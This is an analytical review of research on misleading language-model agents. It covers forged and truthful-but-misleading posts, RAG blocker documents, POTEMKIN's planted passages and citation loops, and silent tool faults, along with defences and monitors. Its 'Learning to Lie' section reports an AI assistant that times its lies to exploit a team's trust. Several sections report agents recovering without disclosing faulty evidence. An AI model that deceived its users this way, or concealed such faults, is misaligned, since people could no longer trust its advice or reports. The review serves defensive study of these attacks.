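The eight proprietary victim models accepted the rumours in 74.4% of trials on average, and the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accepted them in 70.6%. Claude 3 Haiku was the most susceptible at 91.5%, and the much newer Claude 4.5 Haiku was the least at 42.4%. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their rates by three to five percentage points.

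These results complicate the old advice that a cover story should be 80 to 90% true. Here every post was meant to be true and the victim made the false connection itself, so counting true statements would not detect the deception. MisBelief gives the advice some support, since GPT-5 believed the subtle distortions more than the outright falsehoods after seeing the evidence (3.91 against 2.86). But GPT-5 also doubted the outright falsehoods more to begin with, so the evidence raised its belief by similar amounts, 1.97 and 1.67 points. Neither study varied the share of truth while holding everything else fixed, so the 80 to 90% figure is still untested.

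A wartime cover story also usually gave the enemy an explanation, such as the reinforcement of Malta, that the enemy could check against the facts. The colluding agents let the victim come up with its own explanation. Their method is closer to the false map at Alam el Halfa, which the Germans trusted partly because they had captured it themselves.

On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the deception succeeded 77.0% of the time with the full procedure, 69.7% without the agent that ordered the posts, 63.5% without the critic's feedback, and 26.8% when a single agent did everything from one prompt. Success peaked at 11 to 15 posts and fell at 16 to 20, which Hu and colleagues attribute to contradictions and overload. However, content also varied between these groups, so the number of posts may not be the cause.

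Asking more agents did not solve the problem. The system still accepted more than half of the rumours when five victim agents voted, or when another model reviewed their reports together with the posts. All five had read the same posts, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

"Acceptance" is weaker than belief here, because the researchers asked whether the posts supported the rumour, not whether it was true. Some of the unverified rumours may also have been true. The posts were rewritten tweets, and their accuracy depended on checks by GPT-4.1-mini, which also drafted them.

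### Telling influence from support

In a follow-up published in November, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor can't separate deception from good evidence by looking for posts that have an unusually strong effect on a model's belief, because a misleading hint can move a model as far as decisive evidence. They showed each post on its own to six small models and identified the one that raised belief in the rumour most. Deleting that post from the full set overturned the model's acceptance in 15.5% of sets on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But when they built artificial cases in which the posts really did prove the conclusion, the models' responses showed much the same pattern.

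They therefore built a monitor that examines what each post establishes, regardless of how the model reacts. For example, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals suggest that an airport has closed, while an accurate official notice establishes it. If the posts strongly suggest a claim but no single post establishes it, the monitor warns the agent. The researchers also gave the agent a new option, "uncertain".

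The monitor flagged 91.1% of the deceptive sets but only 4.4% of ordinary reports about the same events. Four models made better decisions when they had the warnings and the new option. The improvement was 11 to 29 percentage points when the posts used real names and 6 to 14 points when new versions used fictional ones.

Much of this improvement may come from the models accepting fewer claims of every kind, true ones included, and someone who wanted to confuse them could exploit that. A decision counted as correct if the agent accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. There were 158 rumours and only 80 true claims, so an agent that accepted nothing would have been right 66% of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% with fictional names, and less than that with real ones. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims when the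 agents had presented them in the same suggestive way.

### An adviser that chooses when to lie

The deceivers described so far try to win one argument at a time. An adviser that stays with a team can also choose when to lie, and use its honest answers to earn trust. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studied this with 25 teams of three students and an AI assistant. Each team answered 25 trivia questions. After discussing a question, each student divided points among the three students and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever had answered correctly, so it did well if its students knew whom to trust.

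For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it decided each round whether to lie, using a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it backed the most accurate student so far, if that student was wrong. Twelve teams faced a version that used a psychological model of trust, and 13 faced one trained on data from earlier teams.

Both versions lowered the average score. If the attack had no effect, a drop as large as the learned version's would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For the psychological version the figure was 12%, which is weak evidence. The students came to distrust the assistant, but only after they had lost points because of it, and they never learned to favour their best teammate. The learned version did more damage than the psychological one, which suggests that timing mattered, but the experiment does not show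 how much because no team faced an assistant that gave wrong answers at random times.

Musaffar and colleagues then replayed the games for four language models. The models saw the players' answers, their past results and the chat, but not the questions. They divided the points themselves. The attack lowered all four models' scores. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, mainly because they had scored highest without the attack. DeepSeek-R1 still finished slightly ahead of the human teams over the whole game. The assistant had planned its lies around the humans' results, so a deceiver that adapted to the language models might have done more harm.

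An agent that judges a source's reliability by its track record has the same weakness. A review site could be right about kettles and toasters for a year and lie only about the heater, and its record would make the lie look credible. The students also learned the correct answer after every round, which a shopping agent rarely does.

### Persuasion over several turns

Arguments without any documents can also change a model's answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but left that exchange out of the conversation so it would not affect later turns.

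Resistance varied widely. GPT-4o-mini avoided switching to a wrong answer on 84% of the general-knowledge questions but only 43% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B did so on only 4% and 2%, and most of its switches came after the first message. Qwen 2.5-7B was more resistant on average than Qwen 2.5-72B, so size did not guarantee resistance.

Asking a model to state its confidence made it easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers had expected that it might strengthen the model's beliefs, as stating an attitude can in people. When a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually fallen over the preceding turns. These models seem to have become unsure before adopting the wrong answer, like the half-misled commander in the landing example, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that stage.

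Huang and colleagues also tried two defences on questions where each model had already given way to some form of persuasion. One was an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The other was training on 400 such questions, with examples that identified the persuasive tactics. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch to a wrong answer:

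| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

A one-line instruction worked nearly as well as training for some models and better for others. But the messages always argued for the wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. The same training could make a model keep a wrong answer after a genuine correction. The six models are also old and mostly small, and none was among the most capable available when the study came out.

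### Documents that make a system decline to answer

The clearest experiment on evidence built to confuse tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection for the documents most similar to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document, called a blocker document, can stop such a system from answering. The system retrieves it along with four genuine documents, then replies that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe.

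A question counted as "jammed" if the system answered it before the researchers planted the document but not afterwards. They sampled 100 questions each from a collection of Wikipedia pages and a collection of web pages. Across six small open-weight models, their main method jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the search method and the kind of refusal they aimed for.

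There is little evidence about larger models. Attacks designed against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash jammed three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively. Documents designed for one of the six small models seldom worked on another, with success rates of at most 19%.

Whether a blocker document creates ambiguity in Daniel and Herbig's sense depends on how the attacker makes it. The main method searches by trial and error for a string of text that triggers a refusal. The string need not make sense to a person, so it is closer to a technical fault than to a believable false threat. A second method comes closer to ambiguity-increasing deception by using GPT-4 to write ordinary prose suggesting that the answer is uncertain, such as a remark that details of where a film was shot are elusive. This method jammed between 1% and 53% of the questions and usually did worse than the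 main one.

The experiment measures whether the system answers, not whether it is unsure. A system that has been given four genuine documents and replies "the context does not provide enough information" may be confidently wrong about their contents. As with the falsely postponed landing, inaction alone doesn't show whether the target was convinced of something false or confused.

The deceiver may care only about the effect. Shafran and colleagues describe a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. The heater's seller would be content if a shopping agent reported that the reviews contained too little information about safety. A refusal contains no false claim to check, and AI systems refuse so often that people are unlikely to notice one more.

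### Conflicting documents and authorless noise

If a deceiver can't control everything an agent reads, the agent will probably see genuine documents alongside the forged ones. Amirshahi (2026) studied such mixtures in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. In the first of its two studies, six models answered health questions using retrieved documents. Their answers agreed almost entirely with the experts' when the documents were helpful, but agreement could fall close to zero when the documents were written from scratch to mislead. Adding one helpful document to an otherwise hostile set improved the results substantially.

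In the second study, five models judged scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from news reports. They often reversed their verdicts when the evidence switched between supporting and opposing a claim. When two documents disagreed, the models struggled to give stable verdicts, and the order of the documents affected the result, although it should not under Bayes' rule. A deceiver who can influence the order of search results might therefore be able to sway a model's verdict without changing the documents.

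In both studies, documents written to mislead did more harm than harmful material already online. This agrees with MisBelief, where forgeries worked only after they had been polished. Tests that use misinformation collected from the web therefore probably understate what a determined deceiver could achieve.

These results and those for blocker documents fit Daniel and Herbig's view that misleading a target is harder than confusing it. A deceiver trying to mislead a model has to keep helpful documents out, because even one can spoil the attempt. One blocker among four genuine documents can be enough to stop a model from answering. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models, questions and measures.

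Unlike deliberately misleading evidence, the noise in the grid game isn't designed to produce a particular mistake. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one difficulty at a time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more often with a moderate amount of misreading than with none. With only five games at each setting, this may be luck. An adversary, however, would have no reason to choose a level of noise that helped the models.

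Visible uncertainty could also prompt better behaviour. When more of the map was hidden, GPT-5 mini more often accepted a penalty to reveal nearby squares, and it did best when the most was hidden. On the largest grid with every difficulty active, its successful games took 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2. Misleading evidence makes the situation look clear, so it doesn't prompt the agent to check. An adversary who wants to confuse an agent leaves the uncertainty visible, but may also control what the agent finds when it checks.

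### Why there is less research on confusion

Studies have tested evidence built to convince models much more than evidence built to confuse them. MisBelief, the true-fragment experiments and the persuasion study together used about 7,100 false claims, rumours and questions. The blocker-document study used 200 questions, and only ten with each of the larger models it attacked directly. The Waterloo thesis includes conflicting evidence, but it starts from the question of whether models follow whichever side the documents take. POTEMKIN is an exception because it gives agents both false claims and false paths.

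One likely reason is that benchmarks mostly count wrong answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right and ten wrong. An attacker then jams 60% of each group, leaving 36 right answers, four wrong ones and 60 refusals. The system is now much less useful, but it gives four wrong answers instead of ten, and its error rate among the questions it answers is still 10%. If a benchmark counted only wrong answers, the attack would appear harmless or even look like an improvement.

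Shafran and colleagues similarly found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be easier to jam, perhaps because those scores partly reward reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. They argue that resistance to jamming should be a separate safety metric.

Even on a scale with a midpoint, an average alone can't distinguish uncertainty from a mix of belief and disbelief. GPT-5's scores for MisBelief's outright falsehoods averaged 2.86, near the midpoint of 3, but their standard deviation was 1.29. GPT-5 must have believed some of the claims and rejected others, because uncertainty about every claim would have kept its scores close to 3.

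Scoring habits are probably only part of the explanation. Refusals are harder to recognise than wrong answers. Shafran and colleagues found that one jammed reply was more similar to the system's normal answer than to a standard refusal, so they had to use another language model to judge whether each reply answered the question. A refusal can also be correct, so to score one, an experimenter has to know whether the evidence justified an answer. A false claim is easier to score because the experimenter knows from the start that the model should not accept it. Attackers may also have more obvious uses for a false answer than for a missing one.

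Experimenters could measure confusion by penalizing delay. The grid game already does something like this by recording steps and penalties as well as wins. A test of a shopping agent could count the extra searches it makes, the purchases it puts off and the warnings it leaves out after reading contradictory reviews. The test would also need matching cases in which the evidence really is insufficient, so that an agent could not do well by always answering.

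## An experiment that feeds agents both false claims and false paths

POTEMKIN, a test built by Zhan and colleagues, measures both the answers agents get wrong and the effort they waste. In one set of experiments, it plants false claims in an agent's search results. In another, it adds fake academic papers that cite one another in a circle. The two sets total more than 11,000 runs.

### How the test works

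POTEMKIN is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It lets the agent's call through, alters the tool's result, and passes it on in the usual format. The agent's instructions don't mention this. Zhan and colleagues used saved copies of search results and papers so that every agent saw the same material. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the forgeries, and no Gemini model was tested as an agent. The main experiments used five models from 2024, each limited to ten tool calls per task.

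In the false-claim experiments, agents judged 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims with fact-checkers' verdicts. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were forged. The drift rate is again the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong.

In the false-path experiments, agents wrote literature reviews, for example on the most influential papers about Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. They could search for papers, open one, and list its references. The database held 9,878 real papers and their citations. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another in loops of two, three or five steps. A shopping agent would face something similar if three review sites cited one another in a circle as the source of the heater's tip-over test. The agent could follow the links indefinitely without reaching a test.

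These experiments have two measures. The trap entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent visits at least one fake paper. Wasted budget is the share of an agent's paper visits that go to fakes:

wasted budget = visits to fake papers / visits to all papers

An agent that visits three fake papers and one genuine one has wasted 75% of its visits. Despite its name, the metric is calculated from the visits the agent made, not the ten calls it was allowed.

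### One forged passage in ten

The first forged passage caused most of the increase in wrong verdicts. With no forgeries, the agents got 7.9% of their verdicts wrong on average. This drift rate rose to 40.2% with one forged passage in ten, 55.8% with three, and 57.9% with five.

| Agent | No forgeries | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
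| Llama 3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

The first of these steps is the most worrying, because nine of the ten passages were still genuine. In Amirshahi's thesis, one helpful document in an otherwise misleading set could be enough to correct many answers, but here nine genuine passages often weren't enough. The forgery may have had an unfair advantage, because its writer aimed it at the exact claim, whereas a genuine search result may only discuss the same topic. Still, the agents rarely went wrong without the forgery, so they could usually reach the right verdict from the genuine passages and their trained knowledge.

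Qwen 2.5 did much worse than the others, but it also completed fewer runs. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to an 82% error rate in the service that ran the model, and the runs it did complete may not be typical.

### Plain news style persuades most

Zhan and colleagues wrote the forgeries in three styles. The formal style used citations and statistics, the neutral one read like a news agency report, and the informal one was vague and hedged. The neutral style did the most damage to all five agents. Its drift rate was 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for the formal style, which the researchers had expected to be the most effective, and 36.9% for the informal one.

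In one example, the agent had to judge whether New Zealand's Abortion Legislation Act 2020 allows controversial abortion methods, a claim that AVeriTeC marks as false. The planted passage correctly stated that the 2020 Act removed abortion from the Crimes Act, then added that the 2020 Act does not prohibit particular procedures. GPT-4o judged the claim true with high confidence and cited both statements as its reasons.

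Zhan and colleagues think that models learn in training to distrust text that tries hard to persuade and to accept plain statements without question, but the experiment does not test this. Another possible explanation is that news-style passages state the false claim more directly, while formal ones use some of their length for citations. Whatever the reason, a defence that looks for exaggerated or authoritative language would miss the forgeries that worked best.

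### Cautious wording

Another experiment used pairs of claims that differed only in how certain they sounded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Hedged wording roughly doubled the share of true claims that agents rejected, from 6.8% with confident wording to 14.5%. It only slightly reduced the share of false claims they accepted, from 45.7% to 43.1%.

Rejecting hedged claims more often than firm ones is illogical, because the claim that results suggest something is weaker than the claim that they prove it, and so more likely to be true. Zhan and colleagues warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. If the heater's seller could get a tool to return "the test suggests the heater may keep running" instead of "the heater keeps running", it would not need to contradict the laboratory.

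But the evidence for this effect is thin. The percentages for individual agents imply about 15 true claims each. The overall figures are consistent with ten errors in 69 verdicts against five in 73, a gap that could be due to chance. Eight of the ten errors came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Hedging made no difference to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on true claims, and Qwen 2.5 did slightly better with it.

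Other work suggests that wording may have some effect. The memory system Nous failed every case in which the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), 13 of 15 model configurations changed their probabilities less when evidence began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented the same evidence as something learned. But that experiment tested reported speech, and giving hearsay less weight is often sensible.

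### Fake papers that cite one another

The first five agents entered the trap in 59.1% of runs on average, ranging from 5.6% for Llama 3 to 96.1% for Qwen 2.5. No agent entered a trap in a control experiment without fake papers, but this result was guaranteed because there was no trap to enter. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless take it as confirmation that the vulnerability is genuine.

The researchers also varied how convincing the fakes were. The best fakes were attributed to leading journals and conferences. The middling ones were attributed to lesser venues and contained small inconsistencies, and the worst were attributed to venues that do not exist. Agents entered 55.4%, 53.5% and 26.4% of these traps, respectively. They can therefore spot a crude fake some of the time, but a middling one works almost as well as the best. GPT-4o still entered 52.4% of the crudest traps, while Claude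 3.5 Sonnet entered 7.4%.

A high entry rate is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks, because an agent enters the trap by visiting just one fake paper. A careful researcher would also open a survey that appeared to come from a major conference and to have 450 citations, in order to check it. The agent's behavior after that matters more, and those results are less dramatic than the phrase "policy collapse into infinite loops" in the paper's abstract suggests.

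Agents that entered a trap retrieved 3.8 papers on average, 2.0 of them fake. About 55% of their retrievals were therefore wasted, but that was only two of the ten calls allowed. Across 2,308 runs, agents avoided the fakes in 41.5%, visited them without going back in 27.0%, and returned to one once in 30.6%. They returned two or more times in 0.9%, or about 20 runs.

Short visits probably also explain why the length of the loop made little difference. An agent that retrieves two fake papers and then stops will not find out whether the loop has three steps or five. Wasted budget was 55.1% for loops of two steps, 54.2% for three and 56.3% for five, but these figures may not support Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that traps work equally well at any size.

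The more serious harm may be in the finished reviews. In the examples that Zhan and colleagues print, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 both listed a non-existent survey of Adam among the key papers. The agents had lost little time over the false reference, but it would mislead a reader who relied on either review.

### Agents that hardly use their tools

Llama 3 had the lowest entry rate, 5.6%, because it hardly looked at any papers. It typically read the list of search results and answered from that. Zhan and colleagues count an agent as "engaged" if it retrieves at least one paper and follows at least one set of references. Llama 3 did so in only eight of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those eight. Its low entry rate is therefore not evidence that it is good at judging which references to follow.

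| Agent | Entry rate, all runs | Engaged runs | Entry rate, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Llama 3-70B | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |

Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting both rates and treating agents with low engagement as untested. This is good advice, but the rate for engaged runs can understate an agent's resistance, because it leaves out runs in which the agent followed no references because it distrusted the search results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noticed that papers it expected were missing and fell back on what it already knew, so its real resistance probably lies between its two rates.

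Llama 3 used its tools more when Zhan and colleagues ran it with Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and tries again. The share of engaged runs rose from 1.8% to 11.4%, and the entry rate within those runs fell from 87.5% to 68.6%. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as genuine robustness, but the 87.5% figure is based on eight runs, so one fewer entry would have lowered it to 75%.

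Unused tools also complicate the results for the two defences tested. One, perplexity filtering, removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other, called spotlighting in the paper, tells the agent to scrutinise what its tools return.

| Defence | False claims succeed | False paths succeed | Tasks completed with honest tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
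| Filtering | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

Both defences stopped every false path, but the agents then failed about half of their ordinary tasks. According to a chart in the paper's appendix, the filter at its default setting caught every false path because it flagged everything, including all the honest material. At a looser setting, it still flagged 70% of the honest material. The false claims were harder to stop than the false paths. Zhan and colleagues suggest this is because forged text blends in with the normal variation between good and bad sources.

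### Newer models

Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the test on five newer agents. Each agent faced 100 scenarios of each kind. Half of the search passages were forged, and the loops were three steps long. Some runs timed out, so each figure is based on 81 to 100 valid runs.

| Agent | Drift rate | Trap entry rate | Wasted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
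| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Mean | 42.5% | 72.7% | 35.9% |

The mean drift rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%, so newer models seem better at resisting false claims, but they still got more than two in five verdicts wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one in four wrong.

The newer agents entered more traps, with a mean entry rate of 72.7% against 59% for the first group. Zhan and colleagues describe the rate as "essentially unchanged", but that is true only when excluding Llama 3 from the first group, which makes the two means identical. The increase may be a side effect of competence, since an agent that reads more papers will encounter more fake ones.

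Zhan and colleagues do not discuss an apparent improvement in the wasted budget. If they calculated it over trapped runs only, as they did for the first group, it fell from about 54% to 36%, and to less than 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Those two agents still opened fake papers in more than half of their runs but spent a much smaller share of their visits on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so these figures are at best a guide to early 2026.

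### Whether resisting one attack means yielding to the other

In the paper's abstract, Zhan and colleagues claim that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other", but elsewhere they claim that the two kinds of vulnerability are unrelated. If the abstract were right, the agents that resist false claims best would tend to enter the most traps. A developer could not use an agent's drift rate to predict its entry rate if the two vulnerabilities were unrelated.

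Their own figures do not show the inversion. From lowest to highest drift rate with half the passages forged, the first group runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5. From lowest to highest entry rate, it runs Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5. These orders are similar. A rank correlation measures how similar, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical). With *d* as the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* as the number of agents, it is

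ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Four of the five agents shift by one place between the two rankings and Qwen 2.5 stays in the same place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is +0.8. In the newer group, Σ*d*² is 10 and ρ is +0.5. Llama 3's unused tools do not explain the first result, because ρ is still +0.7 when the agents are ranked by their entry rates in engaged runs.

Both correlations are positive, the opposite of an inversion, but five agents per group are too few to conclude much. Two random orderings of five agents would have a correlation of +0.8 or more about once in 15 attempts, and +0.5 or more over a fifth of the time. The data are compatible with either a shared skill or no relationship.

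An agent's drift rate and trap-entry rate aren't directly comparable, because it takes much less for an agent to enter a trap than to accept a false claim. Zhan and colleagues seem to have seen an inversion because individual agents scored well on one test and badly on the other. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate, 26.3%, yet still entered 58% of the traps. Among the newer agents, however, that was the second-lowest entry rate.

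Their other evidence comes from a classifier, a simple statistical model that they trained to predict which false-claim attacks would succeed from features such as hedging and signs of authority. They then used it to predict which false paths would succeed, and also did the reverse. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.55 when they trained on claims and tested on paths, and 0.58 when they trained on paths and tested on claims. They had decided beforehand that about 0.5 would mean the mechanisms were distinct and more than 0.6 would mean they were shared.

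These scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but their 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.67 and 0.53 to 0.62, both extend past the 0.6 threshold. The second also excludes 0.5, so there may be a slight overlap. The number of tool calls was among the best predictors of a successful false path, but it may partly be a result of the trap, since an agent that follows fake references makes more calls.

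More importantly, the classifier tests whether the features that make a false claim succeed also make a false path succeed, not whether the agents that resist one also resist the other. The classifier result and the positive correlations can therefore both be right, just as the same pupils may come top in arithmetic and French even though long numbers make only the arithmetic questions harder.

Developers should still test for both kinds of attack, because even if the correlation were +0.8, an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. Zhan and colleagues ran the two kinds in separate experiments, so their results do not show what happens when an adversary combines them, such as by using a ring of fake papers to support a false claim.

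### Whether the circular paths create ambiguity

The planted claims are misleading deception, since they push an agent towards one wrong verdict. The circular paths are harder to classify. They delay the target, as ambiguity-increasing deception does, but in Daniel and Herbig's account that delay comes from doubt. An agent can follow fake references without doubting anything, because its task is to find papers.

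Qwen 2.5 seems to have been falsely certain about what the literature contains, since it rated its confidence as high in a review that cited the fake survey. DeepSeek-V3 came closer to confusion. It reported medium confidence and said it could not retrieve the foundational papers, but it kept following the fake references. These are single examples, with no record of what the agents believed before they saw the fake material.

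Zhan and colleagues say that the paths trap agents whatever the agents believe, but their results for crude fakes count against this. Papers from invented venues trapped about half as many agents as papers from famous ones, and the numbers would have been equal if an agent's opinion of a paper made no difference. So although the paths don't depend on uncertainty, they do seem to depend on the agent finding a fake paper worth opening.

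The part of POTEMKIN most like engineered ambiguity is the false-claim condition with five forged passages and five genuine ones. A confused agent should abstain in this condition, but the drift rate excludes abstentions, which can distort it in either direction. Suppose an agent judges 100 claims and gets 43 wrong, and extra forgeries then make it abstain on 20. Its drift rate falls from 43% to 29% if it would have got all 20 wrong, and rises to 54% if it would have got them all right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift rate fell from 43.3% to 36.2% as the forgeries rose from three to five. It may have noticed the conflict and abstained more often, or the change may be chance. The results tables do not include abstention counts, which would help to show which explanation is right.

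The agents also had no independent source to check. They could look for inconsistencies and express doubt, but every tool result came through the same program, so the adversary could have altered anything a new search returned. An agent in that position is often right to abstain when five passages contradict five others. The condition with one forged passage in ten is a fairer test of judgement, because the agent probably already had most of the evidence it needed.

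Access to honest sources helps only if agents use it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 genuine web pages and tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In runs where an agent had seen a fake brand, it searched for independent evidence about that brand and then opened an honest page it had not yet read only about 2% of the time. A prompt warning about poisoned pages raised this to 17%.

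## What agents do with a result that does not fit

An agent that finds honest evidence still has to deal with the conflict with what it read earlier. Suppose the shopping agent has read that the heater passed its tip-over test, then learns from the manual that the heater has no tip-over switch. To handle this well, the agent must notice the conflict, report it, work out the cause and change its plan. It can do some of these steps without the others. It might notice the conflict and buy the heater anyway, much as some attacking agents act on traps they have recognised. Or it might choose another heater for its lower price and never mention the test.

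Research on this began with *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers and found that the models often copied them. The paper treats detecting a failure, finding its source and planning a recovery as separate steps. Naming the problem should be a separate step too, because users, other agents and the same agent at a later time may rely on what the agent writes down.

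### Replacing one result in a run that had succeeded

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an experiment on runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue, leaving all later tool outputs unaltered. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of change.

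The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of judged runs, but in 54.8% of all judged runs they did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. The choice of model affected recovery most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluently written evidence was wrong. Similarly, in POTEMKIN, crude fake papers trapped fewer agents than convincing ones did.

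A silent recovery can happen in at least three ways. The agent may have noticed the problem and not mentioned it, later honest results may have outweighed the false one, or the agent may never have needed the tool output. The third is plausible for HotpotQA because models know many of the answers from training. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-4o on these questions by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. It scored 65.8 out of 100 with honest search results and 52.7 with no evidence. The 87.5% therefore partly reflects what the models already knew, and an agent shopping for a heater that went on sale last month would not have such knowledge.

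### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

Whether an agent notices a problem depends heavily on whether the tool returns an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks with simulated systems for purposes such as travel booking, file storage and share trading. Each faulty run contained one fault, and later tool calls worked normally. In some runs the tool returned an error, such as a timeout. In others it returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

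Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs in which the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms. A model judged from the agent's words whether the agent had noticed a problem, so an agent that noticed but said nothing was counted as not noticing.

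The wrong values hardly changed what the agents did to the simulated system. The agents left it in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. But this measure covers the files an agent changed or the trips it booked, not what it told the user. An agent could read a wrong fuel level, report it to the user, and still count as having recovered.

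Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test called ToolMaze that separates whether a fault is visible from whether it lasts. It has 400 tasks, each a chain of simulated tools, such as one that looks up a share price and another that converts it to euros. An open fault returns an error message. A silent one returns a normal-looking reply with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. A passing fault affects only the first call, while a lasting one affects every call to that tool. An agent recovers by trying again, using another tool, or stopping if the task has become impossible. These are the average recovery rates for nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail:

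| | Open fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passing (trying again works) | 81% | 28% |
| Lasting (needs another tool, or stopping) | 38% | 18% |

Recovery was 37 percentage points lower on average when the fault was silent. The figures for passing faults are more informative because repeating the call works whether the fault is open or silent. Agents could evidently repeat a call, since they recovered from 81% of the open passing faults, but in most of the silent cases they seem not to have realised that they needed to. The gap is smaller for lasting faults mainly because agents seldom recovered even from the open ones.

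These silent faults were also easier to spot than a good forgery. Many broke a law of physics, contradicted themselves or had nothing to do with the request. A deceiver would remove such signs, as MisBelief's forgers did when they revised their evidence.

With silent passing faults, the warning in the instructions raised the share of tasks completed from 6% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without any faults, the two models completed 77% and 71%. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a similar instruction, to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected, but it made no clear difference. ToolMaze's warning was more specific. It told agents to check for missing fields and unreasonable values, and it explained what to do if they could not finish. The two studies also used different models and faults, so the wording may not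 fully explain the difference in results.

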